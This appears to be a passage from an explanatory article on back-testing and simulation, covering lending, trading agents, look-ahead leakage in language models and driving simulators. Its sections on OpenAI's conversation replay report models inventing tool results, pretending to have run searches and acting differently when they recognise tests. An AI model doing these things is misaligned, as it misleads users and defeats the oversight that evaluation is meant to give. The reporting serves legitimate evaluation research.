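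With so few matches, the estimates became absurd. Under one weighting method, a rule of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors' decisions. Only untreated patients counted towards that rule's score, and doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill. An outcome model failed differently, predicting a score of about 70 for the learned rule when the doctors' decisions scored about 30 and a score of 50 already meant that no patient died. To reach 70, the rule would have had to save every patient and discharge them from intensive care within a day, on average.

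Gottesman and colleagues also examined a simpler check used by other researchers, which plots the death rate against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the rule recommended. Deaths were lowest where the two doses agreed, but this was not good evidence for the rule. The plots looked much the same for a rule that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

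Nobody tried the learned rule on real patients, and these results show that the available methods could not determine how it would have performed. Newer learning algorithms do not solve this problem, because the number of matching patients depends on the doctors' past choices and on how far the new rule departs from them. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate only rules that stay close to what doctors already do.

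### Decisions that change later events

All these methods assume that an outcome depends only on the decision made in that case. That assumption is roughly true when a lender gives 200 people a longer loan, but it fails when a decision affects other people or when enough decisions together change how people behave.

Trading gives the clearest measurements. On average, the market impact of a large order follows what traders call the square-root law:

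I ≈ c × σ × √(Q / V).

I is the price change as a percentage, σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the total volume traded that day, and c is a constant. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and put c at 0.34, after a correction for bias that halved the raw figure. With that value and a volatility of 2%, an order for 4% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.14%. A trading rule that gains 0.1% per trade in a back-test that ignores market impact could easily lose money on orders of that size. An order a quarter as large has half the effect, so the same rule might still be profitable for a small investor.

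*Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) found the same law in a survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes that economists disagree about why it holds. If prices rise after large purchases only because the buyers had good information, they would have risen anyway, and historical prices need little adjustment in a back-test. If the buying itself pushes prices up, a back-test that ignores this will overstate profits. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence from Tokyo for the second explanation.

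A tester can subtract the average impact from each simulated trade, but cannot tell from the recorded prices whether other traders would have noticed the order and changed their plans.

Predictions can also alter the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when a lender uses a model with settings θ, and define the model's performative risk as

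PR(θ) = the average loss ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ).

A back-test measures the new model's loss on cases produced by the old rule. This is a different quantity from the model's loss in use, unless its predictions have no effect on the cases.

Suppose a lender charged everyone the same interest rate, and 5% of one group of borrowers defaulted. A new model predicts 5% for this group, which matches the past records exactly. The lender then sets interest rates by predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points to the true default rate. The default rate rises to 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6%. Analysts retrain the model to predict 6%, the lender raises the interest rate again, and defaults rise to 6.2%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual default rates converge to 6.25%. Perdomo and colleagues call the resulting model performatively stable, because retraining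 no longer changes it. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point when the loss function is well-behaved and the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model.

A stable model is accurate, but it may not be the best one available. In the example, a quarter more people default than under the flat rate, and the lender's accuracy figures would not show this. Missing outcomes make the problem harder to detect. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers lenders that see repayment only for the applicants their latest model approved, so each round of retraining uses data filtered by the previous model.

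An open-loop replay cannot reveal either effect, because its record stays the same whatever the new model decides. Importance weights do not help, because they change how much each old case counts, not its outcome. A closed-loop simulation can include such reactions, but only if its builders know roughly what they are.

### Offline estimates against live experiments

Online businesses can check offline estimates, meaning those made from past data, by running an A/B test. They show one version of a system to a random group of users and another version to the rest. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reviewed about 150 applications of machine learning at the travel site Booking.com and found that a better offline score did not necessarily bring more value in randomised trials. An offline score usually measures how well a model predicts what past users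 did, while the company wants to know whether using the model will lead new users to book more.

Some companies have since found offline scores that do predict live results. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a large experiment at the German online shop OTTO. They built a single recommendation model that could serve several test groups at once, each with a different balance of offline scores. This let them see which scores rose and fell with clicks, purchases after a click and units sold. They found significant matches, but OTTO needed a live experiment to learn which offline scores to trust.

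Offline testing has a better record at an on-demand delivery service, according to *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026), which describes a model that ranks shops for each customer. The developers scored earlier versions by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the shop that the customer chose, and improvements in that score had consistently led to better results with live users. They then ran live tests of three new versions that had done well offline. The first raised the rate of first-time orders from a shop by 5.5% and the share of visits that ended in an order by 0.16%. The second raised the first-time order rate by another 0.45%. Conditions favoured offline testing, because each version was a modest change to a system already in use and customers' orders showed the result within minutes. However, the developers had no reason to run live tests of versions that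 did badly offline, so nobody knows how many of those would have done well with live users.

Offline estimates can even beat an A/B test at choosing between two algorithms. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, explain why. An A/B test uses different people for each version, so the two errors are independent. An offline comparison scores both algorithms on the same past users, so the errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel. The variance of a difference is

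Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 × Cov(X, Y).

Suppose an A/B test estimates the performance of two algorithms with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1, while the offline errors have a standard deviation of 2 but a correlation of 0.9. The estimated difference between the algorithms then has a standard deviation of 1.41 in the A/B test and only 0.89 offline. If one algorithm is truly better by 1, the wrong one comes out ahead 24% of the time in the A/B test and 13% of the time offline. This assumes that the offline method is equally biased for both algorithms, which is plausible when they are similar but much less plausible when one takes actions that are rare in the record. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses importance weights to make A/B tests more precise, and also finds large gains when the algorithms are similar and none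 when they have no useful overlap.

Monedo's random approvals allow a comparable check in lending. Kozodoi and colleagues used the ordinary records to estimate a credit model's performance in four ways, then compared each estimate with the model's performance on the 1,967 randomly approved loans. The bad-loan rate in the table is the share of borrowers who fell behind among the 20–40% of applicants the model rated safest.

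| Method | Typical error in the area under the ROC curve | Typical error in the bad-loan rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Importance weighting | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust estimation | Not available | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Doubly robust estimation did worst because the lender had never observed a result for any refused applicant, and predicting one from 2,409 pieces of information about each person is hard. Bayesian evaluation, Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, draws a random outcome for each refused applicant based on the default risk an earlier model gave them. It then scores the new model on approved and refused applicants together, repeats this many times and averages the scores. The method needs a test sample with the right proportion of refused applicants. It probably did well because the earlier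 risk scores were reasonably good and because Monedo approved loans automatically, so no loan officer had refused people for unrecorded reasons. A lender with poorer scores or more human discretion can expect larger errors.

Some organisations cannot let an AI model decide alone, even in an experiment. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues propose giving the model's recommendations to human decision-makers in a random selection of cases. D'Amour explains in his commentary on their work that experimenters can then compare decisions with and without AI advice, although many outcomes are still missing. Suppose loan officers decide 5,000 applications with advice and 5,000 without. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of people who would default if approved. If the officers with advice approve 30 fewer of these people, they must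 have refused about 30 more of them. For a model that decides alone, the experiment gives only a range, like the 4.2% to 20.8% calculated earlier, though this range can be narrower than one from ordinary records.

Where live tests are possible but expensive, researchers can use overlap to help decide which models need one. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) study systems at Meta that choose which advertisements to show. They estimate the share of a new system's advertisements that would appear in situations the old data barely cover. If that share is small, they trust the offline comparison, and if it is large, they send the new system to an A/B test.

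The lender can create some overlap itself. Suppose it is considering raising its cutoff from 8% to 10%, and 2,000 applicants a year have predicted risks in that range. It could approve a random quarter of them and record that each had a 25% chance of approval. If 45 of those 500 borrowers defaulted, the estimated default rate for the group would be 9%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate would cost the lender its losses on the 45 bad loans, less the interest from the 455 good ones. The lender would still have no evidence about applicants with a predicted risk of 30%.

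## Can language models be back-tested?

The lender's analysts can train their credit model on loans from years one to seven and test it on year nine because they choose its training data. They can't do this with a language model, because its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text up to a date called the training cutoff. Testers can still measure how well the model predicts by asking it about past events as if they were still to come. They can also replay old conversations with a new model to measure how often it misbehaves.

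### Answers in the training data

Suppose the lender wants a language model to assess loan applications from small businesses, and back-tests it on applications from January 2020. The model has probably never seen a given café's accounts, but its training text includes many articles about the lockdowns that closed cafés two months later, so it may recommend refusal for a reason that no loan officer could have had in January. This is look-ahead leakage, and checking the application files won't reveal it, because the information is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

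*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much one model had memorized about past share prices. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements (1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation). It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of that size.

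Uncertain cutoffs complicate the obvious remedy of testing a model only on events after its cutoff. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that the effective cutoff can be months earlier than the date the vendor reports. It can also be later. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, cite models that gave specific details of events after their stated cutoffs.

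A model that can search the web has another source of leaks. Websites edit old articles without changing the publication date, and search engines rank pages by what later turned out to be important. Kong and colleagues give the example of searches limited to pre-2020 documents that still returned material shaped by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias.

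### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Testers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, they conclude that it memorised outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that models can fail this check without memorising any of the answers.

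They used 1,646 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. For each question, c is the probability that the site's users gave before the answer was known, P is the model's probability, and Y is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. The model's score is

s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)².

Each squared term is a Brier score, for which lower is better, so s is positive when the model beats the crowd.

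Zhang and Stadie scored five flagship models only on questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's documented training cutoff. If those cutoffs are right, the training data could not have contained any of the answers. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061, and an auditor would have taken this difference as evidence of leakage.

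The cause was probably recency. A model trained on text up to August has more information about the world in October than in the following May, and it can legitimately use that information. When Zhang and Stadie scored all five models over the same range of dates, the gaps all shrank sharply.

Collecting more questions doesn't help. Let m be the model's measured Brier score on events before the cutoff, h the score it would have had from legitimate knowledge alone, and L the improvement due to leakage. Then

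m = h − L.

Before the cutoff, testers see only m. After it, L is zero, so they can see h, but h can change with the date in any way, so its later values don't determine its earlier ones. If m is 0.15, L could be anywhere from 0 (if h is 0.15) to 0.85 (if h is 1, the worst possible score). The upper end is unrealistic, since a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25. But even if h is no worse than 0.25, L could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, and a larger sample would only make the estimate of m more precise.

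For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out memorisation in a back-test. A model might have learned less about the older period, with memorised answers making up the difference in its score.

### How much a faint memory is worth

Leakage can distort a model's score even if the model only vaguely remembers the outcome. Suppose that without leakage it would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast from 40% to 70%, halfway to certainty, the score drops to 0.09. That improvement of 0.27 is three quarters of what perfect recall would have brought.

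Zhang and Stadie derive this from a simple model in which leaked information pulls the honest forecast H towards the outcome by a fraction w:

P = (1 − w) × H + w × Y.

The remaining error is (1 − w) × (H − Y), so the improvement in the Brier score is

L = (H − Y)² × [1 − (1 − w)²] = (H − Y)² × w(2 − w).

The last factor is 0.75 when w = 0.5, and 0.51 even when w = 0.3. The other factor, (H − Y)², is large only when the outcome was a surprise. If the honest forecast had been 90%, perfect recall would have improved the score by only 0.01. Leakage therefore does the most harm on unexpected events such as the 2020 lockdowns, where the lender most needs a fair test. The formula assumes that leaked information never misleads the model.

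To check it, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks of known size. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens (words and parts of words), including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. They stated the outcomes in one copy's documents and removed them from the other's, so both copies gained the same recent knowledge but only one gained the answers.

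The two copies scored alike on questions whose outcomes the first copy had not seen. One document containing the outcome improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of this pattern but overstated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model used the documents less.

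### Measuring leakage with an outside reference

Testers can measure leakage if they have information from outside the back-test, such as the model's training cutoff. Memorised outcomes stop abruptly at the cutoff, but legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from it, so a sudden jump in error at that date measures the leakage just before it. Estimating leakage for events years before the cutoff requires stronger assumptions.

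The other approach uses a control model that cannot have seen the answers but whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. Developers release versions with different cutoffs, so a suitable control often exists. Suppose a model beats the crowd by 0.05 on questions from before its cutoff and by 0.01 on later ones, a drop of 0.04. If the control's score drops by 0.03 between the same periods, recency explains 0.03 of the model's drop and leakage explains the remaining 0.01. Subtracting the leakage gives a corrected score of 0.04 for the earlier period.

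The leakage estimate depends heavily on the choice of control model. When Zhang and Stadie compared Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with the much older and weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, leakage appeared to be 0.055. When they compared it with GPT-5, which they had chosen for its similar pattern of fading, they found no significant leakage. GPT-3.5-Turbo was too weak to benefit much from recent knowledge, so its score barely fell and the method counted the effect of recency as leakage.

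Zhang and Stadie tested recent models on forecasting questions and found one clear sign of leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time fell by 0.078 at its cutoff in December 2025. That estimate is based on 60 questions from one side of the cutoff and 339 from the other. A comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller drop of 0.034, which was not significant.

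The negative results also don't show that the other models are free of leaks. The tests with GPT-5 as the control could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. They could easily have missed a leak like the one Zhang and Stadie planted with sixteen documents per question.

### Trading agents

Much of the evidence about leakage in decisions, as opposed to forecasts, comes from trading agents. These are programs that collect prices and news, ask a language model what to buy and sell, and send its orders to a broker or a simulator.

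In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ends in October 2023. The agents traded shares in the NASDAQ-100 index over the middle half of 2021 and again over the second half of 2024. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second.

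This is a before-and-after comparison, so it has the weakness Zhang and Stadie describe. Two markets can also rise by the same amount while quite different shares gain the most, and the designers may have tuned the agents on earlier years.

Li, Zeng and colleagues support this with other tests. GPT-4o and two other models answered 2,000 questions about market events in 2022 and early 2023, and average scores ranged from 85% to 93% depending on the type of question. These scores show that the models remembered the events, but not how much of the profit came from memory. The researchers also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the prices with random ones, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. The agents may have relied on memory, or they may have made little use of their inputs and usually recommended buying.

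Their best evidence is an experiment in which they controlled the models' training data. They trained two small models on market data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022, which was included in that data. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data not used in training, it fell by about a fifth.

Wang tried to remove leakage from every part of a back-test. His agents made a decision after every fifth trading day and could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large American companies. They traded through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. In some runs they saw real names. In others, the software replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaled the prices.

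A back-test's result can depend on whether news is matched to prices by date or by the minute. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When he made it wait for the next opening price after each headline appeared, it lost 0.067% per trade. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, because matching by date let the rule trade on them at the four o'clock close, before they had appeared.

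Wang's software checks for other leaks by replaying an agent's recorded answers on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, later information must have reached it. When the chosen days were ones on which the agent made a decision, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted. It can't detect information stored in the model's weights.

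Wang then split each agent's return into the part anyone could have earned by holding the same general kinds of shares and the rest, called alpha, which is attributed to skill at picking them. For example, an agent with half its money in shares gains about 5% without any skill when the market rises 10%. Across 91 runs of six models, no run had a statistically significant alpha, and in the median run, exposure to the market and to broad styles of share accounted for 78% of the return. A mechanical trend-following rule made 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

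A single run is a weak test, because its alpha would need to reach about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%), so the agents as a group probably had no skill at choosing shares. They showed none in 2020 and 2022 either, although all six models had training cutoffs after those years. Evidently a model can have information about the outcome and still not use it when asked for a trading decision.

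Testing only on the months after a model's cutoff avoids the problem of memory but leaves little data. StockBench, a benchmark for trading agents, uses prices from March to July 2025. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that most agents failed to beat holding the shares. Over five months, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.5, so a good agent could easily look bad by chance.

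Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to make longer back-tests usable by suppressing the memory while the model writes its answer. A language model gives every possible next word a score and tends to choose words with high scores. Their method computes these scores twice, once with the financial data (A) and once with a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers about that share and date (B). It then uses

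(1 + α) × A − α × B,

where α is a strength setting and has nothing to do with Wang's alpha. Suppose "buy" scores 2.0 with the data and 3.0 from memory, while "sell" scores 1.5 and 1.0. With α at 0.5, "buy" ends up at 1.5 and "sell" at 1.75, so the preferred decision changes. The method raises α on dates when the model is unusually confident without any data.

In back-tests from 2010 to 2020, the method cut one model's average return by 67%, the largest correction among five models. Li, Wang and Ma also ranked eleven models by Sharpe ratio in those years and again in 2025. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 without the method and 0.85 with it, a small gain for so few models. The correlation may have been high even without the method because the American market rose in both periods, which would have tended to favour models that simply held more shares.

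### Replaying real conversations

Developers also need to know how a model will behave with its users, such as how often it will invent facts or claim to have finished work that it hasn't done. OpenAI estimates this before release by replaying real conversations. It presented this method, which it calls Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026). Despite the name, the method is mostly an open-loop back-test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the details. The company has therefore evaluated its own method, using private data that outsiders can't examine.

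The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages to the current model, each with the conversation that led up to it, and discard everything that came afterwards.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the instructions by which another model grades the replies, and count how many replies show each kind of misbehaviour. That share is the forecast of its rate after release.
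5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The lender could also back-test an assistant that answers borrowers' questions. It would have the new version answer the messages from last month's chats and count how often the assistant promised a payment holiday that the lender doesn't offer.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to those uses. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty or evasion.

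The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best test, because Williams and colleagues registered them before looking at the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the results. They describe the final forecasts as blind to the outcomes but not made entirely before release. For the earlier models, they reconstructed what the method would have forecast.

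### How accurate the forecasts were

Across all the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15. The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, alongside the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
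|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. False statements about tools became three times as common in GPT-5.4, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly.

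OpenAI's usual tests include difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the replay predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six cases the difficult prompts got wrong involved extremist content. No version of the model had failed any of the prompts on that topic, so they predicted no change each time.

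A much simpler baseline, which assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the old one, was harder to beat. Over all 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, the replay was not significantly better than this baseline (p = 0.66). An earlier analysis had given p = 0.20, but a copying error had made the GPT-5.2 rate for invented facts far too low, which favoured the replay. The researchers found the error and published the less favourable result.

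They point out that the replay was closer than this baseline for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and that large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. That is fair, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on cases chosen because they changed. The replay was closer for only 3 of the other 9 behaviours.

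The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The replay predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The researchers also had a success with the same behaviour, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. They later ran their automatic search on replayed GPT-5.1 conversations, and it found the problem. Had they run it in time, they could have known before release. This is only one example, and the fault was fairly common, so it is weak evidence of how many other faults the search would find.

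### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the real product, or because users send the new model different messages. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Write R(5.2) for the rate of a behaviour when GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2 conversations, R(5.4) for the rate when it answers messages from GPT-5.4 conversations, and A for the actual rate. Then

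R(5.2) / A = [R(5.2) / R(5.4)] × [R(5.4) / A].

The left side is the error of the forecast. The first factor on the right is the part due to changed messages. The second is the part due to differences between the test environment and real use, since it compares the same model on the same kind of messages inside and outside the test. The factors can partly cancel. If changed messages raise the estimate by half and the environment halves it, the forecast is only 25% too low.

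Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was in the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software behind the real product, and they have since changed it. Their ChatGPT forecasts end with GPT-5.4, so they don't yet show how much the change helped.

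Changes in users' messages may cause more trouble in future. GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2, and people used the two in similar ways. If a new version could manage someone's bank account, last month's conversations would contain few requests to do so. Rates also vary while a single model is in use, often by more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments may explain some of that. The researchers therefore suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

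An agent that edits files and calls other programs is harder to replay, because those files and programs have changed since the original conversation. Giving an untested model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second language model invent the response to each command. In a trial with about 120,000 sessions of its staff using a coding agent, this second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of online services.

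The researchers gave a judge model one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated session as real 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about what guessing would give. This shows that the sessions look real to a judge model, which is a weaker finding than showing that they forecast misbehaviour accurately.

### Rare behaviour and public data

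OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, since a sample of that size would contain only about one case. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where trouble is likely and then correcting for the oversampling, but this fails if the old conversations contain nothing that would trigger the fault. OpenAI still tests for such faults with difficult prompts and deliberate attempts to break the model.

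Researchers outside the company can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly picked which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

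The average combines very different results for different kinds of behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) singles out six behaviours linked to tool use or long tasks, such as calculator hacking. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed WildChat messages with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, though another OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking. OpenAI checked the forecasts for its own models against private records of actual use. An outsider who applies the method to another company's model has no such records.

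### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If a model misbehaves less when it detects a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves in use. Replaying real conversations should reduce this problem, because people wrote the messages for their own purposes.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers for statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested. Finally, they searched that reasoning for "metagaming" (any reasoning about how others oversee or grade its work).

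| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges the conversation to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming in the written reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Traditional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

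Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. A monitoring model rated how strongly metagaming influenced each decision, from 0 to 100. The average was below 0.1 for real and replayed conversations, but 50.5 for tests that look for scheming and 72.7 for tests that tempt the model to cheat for a higher score. These ratings depend on the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what drove the decision.

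The conditions in this comparison were also unusually favourable to replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations full of an older model's replies, and it might detect that those replies differ from its own.

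## How does simulation test a model, and how is the simulator itself checked?

A replayed conversation stops at the new model's first reply. In a simulation, software generates the user's next message, or the next camera image if the model drives a car, so testers can see the results of the model's actions. They can also choose the situation, repeat it with one detail changed, and let the model fail without hurting anyone. A back-test offers none of this, but testers have to check separately how closely the simulator matches reality.

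### From a recorded drive to a scenario

Suppose a company wants to know how its driving software responds when a van changes lanes in front of the car. It has a log, a recording from a car's sensors, in which a human driver was travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a van travelling at 12 metres per second moved into her lane 30 metres ahead. She braked, and nobody was hurt. Engineers can use this log to recreate the road, the van and the other traffic in a simulator.

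They could also write the scenario by hand, perhaps from a crash report, or turn it into a range of scenarios. Ten distances to the van, ten van speeds and ten levels of tyre grip give 1,000 combinations. Some programs search for the combinations most likely to cause a failure. This is a good way to find faults, but the car's failure rate in these tests doesn't show how often it would fail on the road.

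Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving. Of these, 157 used scenarios generated in simulation, 73 reconstructed scenarios from real-world data, 63 replayed recordings and 37 used predefined tests. Many used more than one source.

### The closed loop and the verdict

A closed-loop simulation of the van scenario repeats four steps, perhaps 20 times a second:

1. The simulator works out what the car's cameras and other sensors would detect and sends this to the driving software.
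2. The software returns commands to steer, brake or accelerate.
3. A model of the car calculates how it moves, given its speed, brakes and tyres.
4. Models of the other road users determine what the van and the rest of the traffic do next.

When the scenario ends, a scoring program checks whether the car hit anything or left its lane, and how close it came to the van. If the van holds its speed, the smallest distance between them is

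g − v × d − v² / (2a),

where g is the distance when the van pulls in, v is how much faster the car is going, d is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. Here v is 8 metres per second. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car in the recorded scenario stays 30 − 4 − 5.3 = 20.7 m from the van and passes easily.

If the van pulls in only 10 m ahead, the smallest distance is 0.67 m, which is still a pass. But if the real car takes 0.6 seconds to brake, a tenth of a second longer than in the simulator, the distance becomes −0.13 m, which means a collision. The same error would not change the result in the 30 m scenario. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that a small timing error can change the result near a braking threshold, while more realistic images may not change the car's behaviour at all.

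### Road users who cannot react

The simplest way to simulate the other traffic is to make it follow its recorded path. This works only while the tested car stays close to the path of the car that made the recording.

In the log, the driver waited two seconds before braking, and the car behind her was 10 m away once both had slowed. The tested software brakes after half a second, so it slows 1.5 seconds earlier and ends up 1.5 s × 8 m/s = 12 m behind her recorded position. The car behind repeats its recorded movements and hits the tested car. A real driver would have seen the brake lights and slowed down.

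A replay can also make the software look better than it is. If a cyclist in the log stopped because the driver sounded her horn, the cyclist will stop in the replay even if the software never sounds the horn.

Engineers can replace the recorded paths with models of how people drive, either based on rules or learned from logs. The other cars then react to the car being tested, but the accuracy of the test depends on whether they react as people would. For example, software tested among simulated drivers who always give way may do badly in real traffic, where some drivers don't.

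### Learned world models as simulators

A conventional simulator calculates movement from equations that engineers have written. A learned world model is trained on recordings to predict what happens next after a given action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe it as a probability distribution,

p(next state, next observation | current state, action),

where the state is the model's internal summary of what has happened so far. Some world models produce video, so the driving software can steer and brake while the model generates the matching camera images. Testers might then ask for the van at dusk in heavy rain without building that scene by hand.

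Realistic video can hide physical errors, as Wang and colleagues point out. The van may look perfect but stop in half the distance a real van needs. Small errors can also build up, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If each frame moves the van 2 cm too far forward, at 20 frames a second it will be 2 m out of place after five seconds.

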